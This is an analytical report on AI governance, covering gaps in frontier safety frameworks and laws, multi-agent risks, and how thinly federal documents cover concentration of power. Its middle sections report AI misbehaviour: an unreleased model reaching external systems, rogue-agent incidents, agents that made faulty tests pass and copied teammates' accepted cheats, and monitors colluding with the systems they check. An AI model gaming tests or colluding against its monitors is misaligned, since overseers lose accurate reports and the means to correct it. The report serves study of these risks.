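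Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes one addition New York made to the definition of "catastrophic risk". A model's escape from control counts only if it happens "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which makes the definition partly circular.

### Catastrophes that the template leaves out

The template suits sudden disasters that one model could cause, but it poorly fits a gradual loss of human influence, in which people hand over decisions one by one until they can no longer take them back. A bank might let AI systems approve its loans, a ministry might let them draft its budget, and voters might rely on them to compare candidates. Each step could be sensible, and every system could pass its safety tests. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls dangers that build up this way accumulative and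 distinguishes them from decisive catastrophes, such as a takeover by a single superintelligent system.

Extreme concentration of power is also missing, although the Delphi panel ranked it among the five most severe risks. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues has a section on human autonomy but none on concentrated power.

Companies and experts have offered several reasons for such omissions. OpenAI's framework covers a risk only if, among other conditions, it is measurable and its harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A gradual loss of influence might be impossible to remedy, but nobody has a test that would show how much one model contributes to it. Cohere excludes self-replicating AI on the grounds that the research is immature, and that reason would apply here too. According to the European footnote, many experts found such scenarios unrealistic.

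Catastrophic harm is hard to measure. The Delphi survey acknowledges that its examples of such harm may not be equivalent, and that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. A legislator who wanted to fine a company for contributing to lock-in would need a much clearer standard.

Frameworks may also leave out concentration of power for less technical reasons. Competition law and constitutions already limit private and public power, so drafters may have assumed that other institutions were responsible for preventing this. California may have excluded the federal government's lawful activities because a state has little authority over the federal government. AI companies are among the organisations that could gain too much power, so they have little reason to include the risk in their own policies.

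The Asilomar principles address the danger of people using AI to seize power. They state that superintelligence should not serve one state or organisation, and that advanced AI should not be used to subvert the civic processes on which a healthy society depends. California's legislators endorsed both principles in 2023, but the state's statutory definition of catastrophic risk includes no equivalent of either. If a company's executives used an internal model to gain control of a government, the company's risk summaries to the state would probably not have to mention the plan, because people would be supervising the model throughout.

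## How frameworks treat agents and groups of agents

The frontier safety template relies on tests of individual models. An AI agent is a model with tools, permissions and instructions, and its risk depends on all of these and on the other agents it interacts with. Companies and legislators have begun to account for some of these factors, and governments and security specialists have written separate frameworks for agents. Neither kind of document deals well with agents that each work as intended but cause harm together.

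### What a test of one model misses

Suppose a company builds two agents from the same model and connects one to its staff calendar and the other to its payment system. The model's test results are the same in both cases, but only the agent connected to the payment system can empty the company's bank account.

Agents are also more likely to make a mistake on longer tasks. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has about a 90 per cent chance of finishing ten steps without a mistake, but only about a 37 per cent chance of finishing a hundred. Real agents may do better, because the calculation assumes they never correct a mistake. But developers cannot safely predict an agent's performance on a day-long task from its results on short ones.

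The timing of tests is another problem. A companion report on agents in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) argues that the usual stages of development, testing and deployment suit models better than agents. An agent that remembers earlier sessions may no longer behave as it did when its developer approved it. According to METR, company policies typically also call for tests during training and after release. That helps, but retesting only the model would not reveal that somebody had given the agent new permissions.

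Agents can also do damage before they are released, because developers use them internally. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of one type after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

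Finally, agents that pass their tests individually can fail together. Suppose a hospital pharmacy buys two purchasing agents to keep 100 doses of a drug in stock. The developer tests each agent alone with 40 doses on the shelf. Each agent orders 60, bringing the stock to 100, and passes.

The pharmacy then runs both agents at once. Each sees 40 doses and orders 60, so the stock rises to 160. Each then sees 60 doses too many and sends 60 back, which leaves 40 again. As long as the agents keep acting at the same moment, the stock swings between 40 and 160 and never settles at 100. Each agent is doing what it did in its test, and both have the goal the pharmacy gave them. The pharmacy could solve the problem by letting only one agent place orders, but the test results would not have shown that this was necessary.

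### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

The pharmacy's problem is an example of miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal act in incompatible ways. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three types of failure: miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

Researchers demonstrated miscoordination with two language models that controlled simulated cars. They trained one on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle and the other on an Indian rule of moving left. Either rule works if everyone follows it, but the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The experiment shows how the failure happens but not how common it is, since the researchers deliberately taught the models opposite rules. The models, versions of GPT-3.5, are now very old.

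Conflict occurs between agents whose goals differ but partly overlap. Hammond and colleagues define it broadly, as any outcome that could be better for at least one agent without being worse for any other. In a 2024 benchmark they discuss, 15 language models managed shared resources such as fish in a lake. Even the most advanced models avoided exhausting the resource in only 54 per cent of cases. Conflict can arise even when every agent serves its own user faithfully. For example, an AI assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later, but if thousands of assistants do this, nobody can get a table.

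Collusion is cooperation between agents that are supposed to compete with or check one another. Besides keeping prices high, it could undermine safety measures. Some developers use one AI system to monitor another, and this protection fails if the monitor helps hide what the other is doing.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to lessen as AI systems get better at communicating. But conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can act on the same troublesome incentives more effectively. A developer therefore can't assume that progress in AI will solve these two problems.

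"Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" also identifies seven conditions that make such failures more likely. Two of them explain the pharmacy's trouble: neither agent knew what the other had ordered (information asymmetry), and each kept reacting to the effects of the other's reactions (destabilising dynamics). Network effects mean that a small change in one agent, or in the connections between agents, can change how the whole group behaves. Selection pressures arise when training or competition rewards undesirable behaviour. Agents may be unable to make promises that others can trust. A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has, and connections between agents give attackers new ways in.

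### Cheating that spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments that tested whether agents copy one another's cheating. The experiments used 20,111 agents running on six commercial models. Vaid preregistered the experiments, recording their design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that recognised the test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it. In most of the team experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier code, with labels showing whether the system had accepted it.

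| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted code | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat | 34% |
| In a network of 256, with no cheating neighbour | 2% |
| In a network of 256, with a cheating neighbour | 44% |

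The rise from 7 to 94 per cent overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because the team agents had also read a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. A later experiment varied only the number of accepted cheats in the record. A single cheat raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent for gpt-5.6-luna, the OpenAI model used for all the figures in the table. The rate rose from 9 to 86 per cent for gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for gpt-5.6-terra.

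Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. So cheating does not spread to every model, though Vaid tested only one Anthropic model.

Agents may have copied the cheats for two reasons. They may have treated the label "accepted" as permission, since copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A cheat in the record also showed agents the only kind of code that passed, which may explain why many copied rejected cheats. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats went on to cheat, so detecting a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading.

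Warnings from honest agents worked much better before the system had accepted a cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the record labelled it as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each and let every agent see the code of six neighbours. Over three rounds, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 per cent where honest agents stayed silent, but ended at only 12 per cent where they posted warnings. The comparison between agents with and without cheating neighbours is less reliable than the other results, because the earlier spread of cheating partly determined which agents had such neighbours.

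The evidence on whether the habit lasts is mixed. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those that started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

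Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results cannot show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work. They are strong evidence, however, that tests of a single agent can mislead. A developer who had tested gpt-5.6-luna on its own might have concluded that it rarely cheats. Vaid recommends that developers also test agents that can see one another's graded work.

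### What company policies and laws cover

Company policies come closest to covering groups of agents in their thresholds for automated AI research. The threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is met if either the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. OpenAI's highest threshold includes producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

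These speed tests would measure the combined work of a thousand agents just as they would measure the work of one model. But they would not show whether the agents were copying one another's cheats. Such copying could make a company's research faster and less reliable.

Some policies also have thresholds for autonomy. Microsoft's second-highest level covers a model that can complete a range of general tasks that would take a person several days. OpenAI's list of risks that need more research includes one multi-agent risk, models "colluding with oversight models", but the version METR quotes has no threshold for it that would trigger safeguards. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026.

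Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* based its misalignment criteria on whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. Version 3.1 puts misalignment and automated research in the same section, which makes sense because an agent that does AI research could influence the training of its successors.

Anthropic has moved furthest from a test of the model alone. Its table of risks has a column for a "capability or usage threshold", and its entry on misaligned AI covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could reach the threshold without training a new model, by giving an existing one more access. Anthropic considers the risk most relevant, for now, to systems that AI companies use internally, because these could manipulate the evidence about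 their own safety. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage. It expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

Stelling and colleagues found measures against loss of control to be "vastly underdeveloped" across the industry. Most companies described research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they could apply.

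California's law and New York's RAISE Act also require large developers to address internal use in their frameworks, though companies can interpret this somewhat narrowly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models deployed externally, but it covers internally used models that might circumvent oversight only "in some cases". OpenAI (2026) published it in May to show how its practices fit the new legal requirements, and says that its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond them.

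Like the company policies, the laws mostly concern what one model does. California's definition of catastrophic risk refers to a single incident "involving a frontier model". If five companies' agents caused a disaster by interacting, each company could argue that its own model had done nothing the definition covers.

### Frameworks written for agents

The companion report to the Singapore Consensus is the broadest attempt so far to bring together practices for managing agents. Casper and Mindermann organise it around ten principles. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part in the wider project.

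| Stage | Principle | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Least privilege | Give an agent only the access its current task needs |
| Design | Traceable identity | Make clear which agent acted and on whose behalf |
| Design | Auditability | Keep logs of actions that nobody can secretly alter |
| Testing | Validated deployment | Test the agent for its setting and introduce it in phases |
| Testing | Adversarial resilience | Prepare for attacks, including through tools and other agents |
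| Testing | Multi-agent stability | Limit failures that arise or spread between agents |
| Operation | Runtime assurance | Check that the agent still behaves as it did when approved |
| Operation | Interruptibility | Let people stop the agent and reverse its actions |
| Operation | Legibility | Make the agent's plans and decisions understandable |
| Operation | Human oversight | Require human decisions at the riskiest points |

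The principles address most of what a model-level test leaves out. Frontier safety frameworks bind the company that trains the model, but the companion report also assigns duties to those who build agents from the model, the organisations that use those agents and the cloud companies that run them. For example, a hospital that gives a purchasing agent access to patient records creates a risk that the model's developer may not know about.

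Some principles may be hard to combine. Auditability requires a detailed record of what agents do, but in Vaid's experiments cheating spread through the shared record. Organisations may need to keep their logs where investigators, but not other agents, can read them.

Human oversight also weakens with use. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity have both warned of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests start approving them without looking. Anthropic's data are more encouraging, because experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

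Casper and Mindermann compare guidance on agents from several other bodies. Singapore's government framework calls for limited permissions, separate identities for agents and human approval of sensitive actions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on agent standards in 2026, and its work covers identity, attempts to hijack agents and threats involving several agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a software security nonprofit, lists the ten main risks in agentic applications. A Chinese standards committee has published a research report on agent safety.

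All four treat interactions between agents as a source of risk. Singapore's framework mentions unpredictable outcomes and cascading effects. OWASP's list includes cascading failures, in which one fault spreads through a system, and recommends limiting the damage a fault can do. The Chinese report covers false information that passes from agent to agent, overloaded resources, and conflicts that leave agents deadlocked. In Casper and Mindermann's account, faults that spread are the most common concern. The Chinese report's deadlocks are closest to Hammond's category of conflict, and none of the four has a category for collusion.

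A new template seems to be forming around permissions, identity, logs and human approval. Casper and Mindermann describe developers as having "independently converged" on some of these controls, and treat the agreement as a guide for others. The evidence for independence is weak. Least privilege is a long-established computer security principle, so developers with security training could all have taken it from the same source. Casper and Mindermann also drew their initial list of hazards partly from OWASP and the Chinese committee, then cited both as evidence of convergence. Officials from the agency behind Singapore's framework helped steer and write the report. This doesn't make the controls wrong, but their record in computer security is a better reason to adopt them than the number of documents that include them.

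These controls come from computer security, which may also explain what is missing. Security specialists mainly protect systems from attackers and faults, and the companion report's controls apply to agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. Casper and Mindermann acknowledge leaving out agents that work exactly as engineered but pursue misaligned goals. They also leave out harm that spreads through society to people who had nothing to do with the agent, and list self-improving agents as a gap for future work.

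Several company policies also cover misalignment and automated research. Collusion and conflict between ordinary commercial agents are more likely to be missed by both kinds of framework. For example, the restaurant assistants are not compromised or malfunctioning, and no company would classify a shortage of tables as a catastrophe. The same pattern could be much more serious if the agents were competing for electricity or hospital beds.

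Finding such problems in advance would require testing agents from different companies together. Casper and Mindermann note that commercial secrecy makes this difficult. Their report lists testing across deployments as a shared responsibility, which leaves it unclear who should organise it.

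## Which risks are thinly covered, and whether copying explains it

Few frameworks cover harm from interactions between AI agents, and counts of the risks covered in AI documents show several other gaps. One of the largest is the risk that AI will concentrate power in a few companies or governments. Experts rank it among the most severe AI risks, yet only 21 of 684 US federal documents mention it, and only one details measures against it. Copying helps explain some gaps in state laws on frontier AI, but it is a poor explanation for why so few federal documents cover concentration of power.

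### Three counts of coverage

Most of the 74 frameworks in the AI Risk Repository are academic papers or preprints. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks cover an average of eight of the 24 subdomains each, and that individual frameworks cover between one and 20. Unfair discrimination is the most common subdomain, appearing in 63 per cent of the frameworks, followed by weapons and cyberattacks in 60 per cent. Multi-agent risk appears in 7 per cent. AI welfare, which concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be able to suffer, appears in 3 per cent.

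Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, used a language model to rate more than 950 laws and policies against the same 24 subdomains. The documents came from AGORA, a collection maintained by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The team first compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. By April 2026 it had rated more than 1,000 documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026). The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the most covered risks are security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable systems, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The least covered are AI welfare, multi-agent risk, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm.

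*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, by Ho Ting Hung and colleagues, uses the same model's ratings for 684 federal documents, including bills that never became law. The documents were last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. Most documents in AGORA are also U.S. federal ones, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

The model scored each document from 1 to 3 on each risk. A 1 means the document does not mention the risk, and a 2 means it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures. A 3, "good coverage", requires measures with clear procedures, which typically take a paragraph or more. Breadth is the share of all 684 documents that score 2 or 3, and depth is the share of those documents that score 3. For example, 332 documents mention security weaknesses in AI systems, a breadth of 49 per cent, and 73 of these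 have good coverage, a depth of 22 per cent.

A document counts only if it addresses the risk itself. A bill that gave universities free computing power might make AI less concentrated, but it would not count under concentration of power unless it mentioned that danger.

No risk has a depth above 50 per cent. Exposure to toxic content comes closest, at 45 per cent, but only 38 documents mention it. No document mentions AI welfare.

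### How experts rated the risks

This section measures importance using the Delphi survey in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which Alexander Saeri and colleagues recruited 272 experts from 37 countries. In September 2025 the experts rated the risks and could explain their ratings. In October they saw how everyone had answered, along with the anonymous explanations, and could revise their ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 completed all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

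For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible (1), minor (2), substantial (3), severe (4) and catastrophic (5). An expert who put 50 points on substantial, 30 on severe and 20 on catastrophic would give the risk a severity of

*0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.7*

and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

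Five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual. Three of them scored 3.49: dangerous capabilities (such as deception or self-copying), weapons and cyberattacks, and competitive dynamics, in which a race leads developers or countries to release unsafe AI. Concentration of power scored 3.47 and false information 3.44. These differences are too small to say which of the five is worst.

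The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. These figures are probably less reliable than the ranking. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme events than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. An outcome also counts as catastrophic if it causes more than $100 billion in losses, even if nobody dies. Anterola and colleagues based their cyber model on an estimate of $500 billion in damage a year, so AI would pass that threshold by increasing the damage by just over a fifth. The 21 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks therefore includes the chance of such losses as well as the chance of a million deaths.

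Specialists may also overrate their own subjects. The survey partly guards against this by also asking all the experts to choose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27 per cent, and concentration of power second, chosen by 24 per cent.

### Severe risks with little coverage

The first five risks in this table are the ones with the highest average severity.

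| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance with mitigations | Federal documents that mention it (of 684) | Documents with good coverage | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 123 | 40 | 33% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 112 or 160 | 48 or 62 | 43% or 39% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 251 | 41 | 16% |
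| False information | 12.8% | at least 5% | 91 | 25 | 27% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 38 | 10 | 26% |
| Multi-agent risk | over 5% | at least 5% | 9 | 1 | 11% |

Most of the top-rated risks get a fair amount of attention. Only three of the 24 risks appear in more federal documents than competitive dynamics. Dangerous capabilities have good coverage in 40 documents, slightly more than unfair discrimination (37), which ethics guidelines had been discussing for years. Concentration of power is the exception, as four times as many documents mention false information. The experts' estimates for concentration of power are uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 25 per cent, but even the bottom of that range is close to the figure for false information.

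The figure for competitive dynamics may be too high. Many American officials want their country to win an AI race, and a language model might count a bill that urges the government to outpace China as a mention of the risk. That would be consistent with the low depth of coverage, since such a bill would contain no measures against racing.

Two other risks have high ratings but thin coverage. Experts gave environmental harm a 12 per cent chance of becoming catastrophic even with mitigations, and inequality and unemployment an 11 per cent chance. Of the 38 federal documents that mention environmental harm, two cover it well. Of the 36 that mention inequality, seven do.

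Hung and colleagues also compared coverage with the same survey's ratings of how vulnerable each of 14 economic sectors is to each risk. They rescaled these ratings from a 1–5 scale to a 0–1 scale, then subtracted the share of the documents on that risk that mention the sector. For example, experts gave finance and insurance the maximum rating for fraud, and 20 per cent of the documents on fraud mention that sector, so the gap is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Finance and insurance also had the largest gap across all the risks. Experts considered it extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks, but in each of the seven broad risk domains, fewer than 30 per cent of the documents mention it. The gaps are useful only for ranking sectors, because nobody expects every document to mention a vulnerable sector.

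A labelling problem affects the fraud example and explains why the table has two figures for weapons and cyberattacks. In the MIT classification, weapons and cyberattacks are subdomain 4.2 and fraud is 4.3. Hung and colleagues reverse the numbers, and their appendix prints each name beside the other's description. Either 112 documents mention weapons and cyberattacks and 160 mention fraud, or the reverse. Both figures are far above the 21 for concentration of power, so that comparison holds either way. But if the documents labelled as being about fraud are really about weapons, it would be expected that only a fifth of them mention banks or insurers.

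### Limits of the counts

Mentioning a risk in a document does not by itself protect anyone. Many of the 684 documents are only proposals, and the study gives a narrow bill the same weight as a major executive order. Good coverage means a document describes its measures in detail, but those measures may still fail. A short document can be effective if it gives a capable agency the power to act.

People may still be protected from risks that AGORA covers thinly, because it mostly leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. American banks, for example, already follow strict rules on fraud and lending, whether or not they use a language model, so the gap for finance may be much smaller than it looks. Competition law could similarly limit some concentration of power.

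The language model's ratings are another source of error. The team compared candidate models' ratings with people's on only six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to find too much coverage in texts that use the language of governance, so the count of 267 mentions of governance failure is probably too high. If the model also overcounted concentration of power, the true figure is below 21, but it could also have missed documents that describe that risk in unfamiliar terms.

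The experts and the model also worked from the same 24 categories. Slattery and Saeri helped write the repository paper, the Delphi study and the federal study, so the three share assumptions about where one risk ends and another begins. The three papers are still informative about risks on the list, because the people who rated severity did not write the federal documents.

AI welfare is on the list, and federal documents clearly omit it, but even here the survey cannot show whether the omission is a mistake. The survey's severity scale did not include harm to AI systems, and the experts disagreed about what they were rating.

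### Whether drafters copied the researchers' lists

If copying causes neglect, documents should have the same gaps as their sources. The 74 frameworks in the repository do not look like copies of a single list. If every author had copied the same eight subdomains, those eight would appear in all the frameworks and the other 16 in none. But only five subdomains appear in more than half of the frameworks, and all but two appear in at least 16 per cent. Smaller groups of authors may still have copied from one another.

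Federal drafters do not seem to have copied the researchers' priorities either.

| Risk | Research frameworks (of 74) | Federal documents (of 684) |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 49% | 6% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 44% | 5% |
| Concentration of power | 41% | 3% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 6% |
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 34% | 49% |
| Governance failure | 27% | 39% |
| Competitive dynamics | 21% | 37% |
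| Multi-agent risk | 7% | 1% |
| AI welfare | 3% | 0% |

Across all 24 risks, the correlation between the two rankings is about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. It falls to about zero without AI welfare and multi-agent risk, which both groups rarely mention. Federal drafters included concentration of power far less often than they would have if they had copied a typical research taxonomy.

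This comparison is rough because people sorted each of the researchers' risks into a single category, while the language model could assign several categories to a federal document. The texts also have different purposes, since a taxonomy should be comprehensive but a bill on military procurement need not be. Federal drafters may also have copied one another. Members of Congress often reintroduce old bills, and each reintroduction adds to the count of the risks mentioned in the first version. The figures rule out wholesale copying from researchers, but not this kind of repetition.

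### Other explanations for the gaps

At least five other causes could produce gaps like these. Each predicts something that researchers could check.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Copying | Authors who borrow most have the same gaps as their source |
| Novelty | Coverage grows as a risk becomes better known |
| Political difficulty | Researchers cover the risk more than legislators do, and coverage changes with the party in power |
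| Poor measurability | Coverage is thin where nobody has a test, and grows once a test exists |
| Legal scope | The gap shrinks once researchers include general laws in the count |
| Lobbying | Coverage shrinks between a bill's first draft and its final version |

Multi-agent risk is new, which explains its thin coverage well. The MIT team added the category only in April 2025, nine months before the federal count ended, and Hung and colleagues found that several of the documents took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, including one that took 664 days. But novelty cannot explain the neglect of concentrated power, which the Asilomar principles warned about in 2017 and two-fifths of the research frameworks include.

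Company policies depend on tests of single models, so they plausibly omit multi-agent risk because it is hard to measure. But difficulty of measurement doesn't generally explain the federal gaps well. A data centre's electricity and water use are easy to measure, yet only two documents cover environmental harm well. Governance failure is much vaguer, and 107 documents cover it well, though the language model may have inflated that number.

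Political difficulty fits the federal figures better. Concentration of power, inequality, the devaluation of human work and environmental harm all raise the question of who should gain from AI and who should bear its burdens. Researchers can list these risks without settling that question, but legislators need a majority. Each of the four appears in at least 32 per cent of the research frameworks and at most 6 per cent of the federal documents. Hung and colleagues also suggest that consensus on these risks is hard to reach. Unfair discrimination is a counterexample because it also divides American politicians, yet 87 documents mention it and their depth is 43 per cent. American law has banned many kinds of discrimination for decades, which may have given drafters a starting point.

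Existing law could therefore raise or lower a risk's coverage. Hung and colleagues observe that risks matching an established regulatory category, such as privacy, tend to get more attention, but they also suggest that drafters avoid duplicating existing rules. Both effects are plausible, but this explanation predicts nothing until someone specifies which one to expect. For concentration of power, the test would be to add competition law, campaign finance law and limits on government surveillance to the count. If these laws address the ways AI could concentrate power, the gap is mostly a product of how AGORA selects documents. They might cover a company that buys up its rivals but do little about an official who replaces reluctant staff with obedient AI agents.

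The effect of lobbying is harder to assess. Saeri and colleagues note that competition tempts AI developers to press for weaker regulation, and the largest developers have the most to lose from rules against concentrated power. But any member of Congress can introduce a bill without the industry's consent, and the federal count includes bills that never advanced past introduction. If lobbyists mainly removed clauses before a vote, many proposals would mention concentrated power and few enacted laws would. The whole collection contains only 21 mentions, so most of the gap must exist before that stage. Lobbyists could still have influenced what legislators thought worth proposing.

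Political difficulty and legal scope seem the most likely reasons that concentration of power is thinly covered, though we cannot separate them with the present data. California's history supports this view. Its legislators had endorsed the Asilomar principles on power before they left the subject out of their 2025 definition of catastrophic risk, so they can hardly have missed it by copying an incomplete list. Copying also cannot explain why they left out automated AI research, because the source material included it. Half of the company policies in METR's comparison cover the subject.

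### Comparing heavy and light borrowers

The best test of whether copying causes neglect would compare documents that borrow a lot with similar ones that borrow little. State guidance on AI in schools would suit this, because some states copied TeachAI's template almost word for word and others did not.

Suppose the template omits the risk that pupils become emotionally dependent on chatbots. If two of the 20 states that borrowed heavily from the template mention that risk, compared with eight of the 16 that borrowed lightly, copying may explain the omission. If both groups mention it equally rarely, the states probably had some other reason to omit it.

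Authors who are short of time may copy more and write less, which could produce the same difference. Researchers could test for this by also checking the risks that the template includes. Haste alone would make heavy borrowers weaker on every risk. If copying is responsible, they should do at least as well as others on the template's risks and worse only on those it omits. The documents would also need to have similar dates, because a risk unknown in 2023 might be widely known by 2026.

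Nobody seems to have run this test on AI risks, but a few cases are suggestive. New York's earlier version had a rule on reporting stolen model weights, which was lost when the state adopted California's definition of a safety incident, so copying clearly created that gap. The federal drafters who borrowed from California later noticed the same weakness and fixed it, so copying does not always leave such gaps.

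The company policies suggest that authors who borrow less do not always cover more. Cohere departed furthest from the common list, and it is the only one of the twelve companies to leave out biological and chemical weapons, which experts rate among the most severe risks. Independent authors miss risks of their own, but if many authors work independently, a risk that one misses is more likely to appear in another's work.

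### When copying spreads attention

Copying can also reduce neglect, as the spread of frontier safety frameworks did for catastrophic risk. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 laws, policies and other instruments on how well they covered 29 risks, from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (measures and a way to enforce them). The average score was 0.64. Companies' own policies covered the risks from frontier AI most strongly, while economic and social risks received almost no coverage from any instrument.

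The scores are one person's judgement, but they fit poorly with the claim that copying causes neglect. The company policies are among the documents with the best evidence of copying, and they cover the most severe dangers better than other documents do. If each company had written its policy without copying, some would probably have covered bias and privacy, as their ethics principles did, and left out biological weapons.

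The same policies show the limit of this benefit. A template draws attention only to the risks it contains. It may reduce attention to other risks if a company considers its work finished once it has covered the standard threats. Nobody has measured how often that happens. Stelling and colleagues gave companies low scores for finding unlisted risks, which is consistent with this effect, but companies that had copied nothing might have scored just as badly.

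Whether copying helped also depends on what the borrower would have done otherwise. Many of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had no frontier safety framework before, so having a structure to copy probably led some of them to test for dangers they would have ignored. New York's legislators, by contrast, were already paying attention to catastrophic risk, since they had passed their own bill on critical harm before they adopted California's text.
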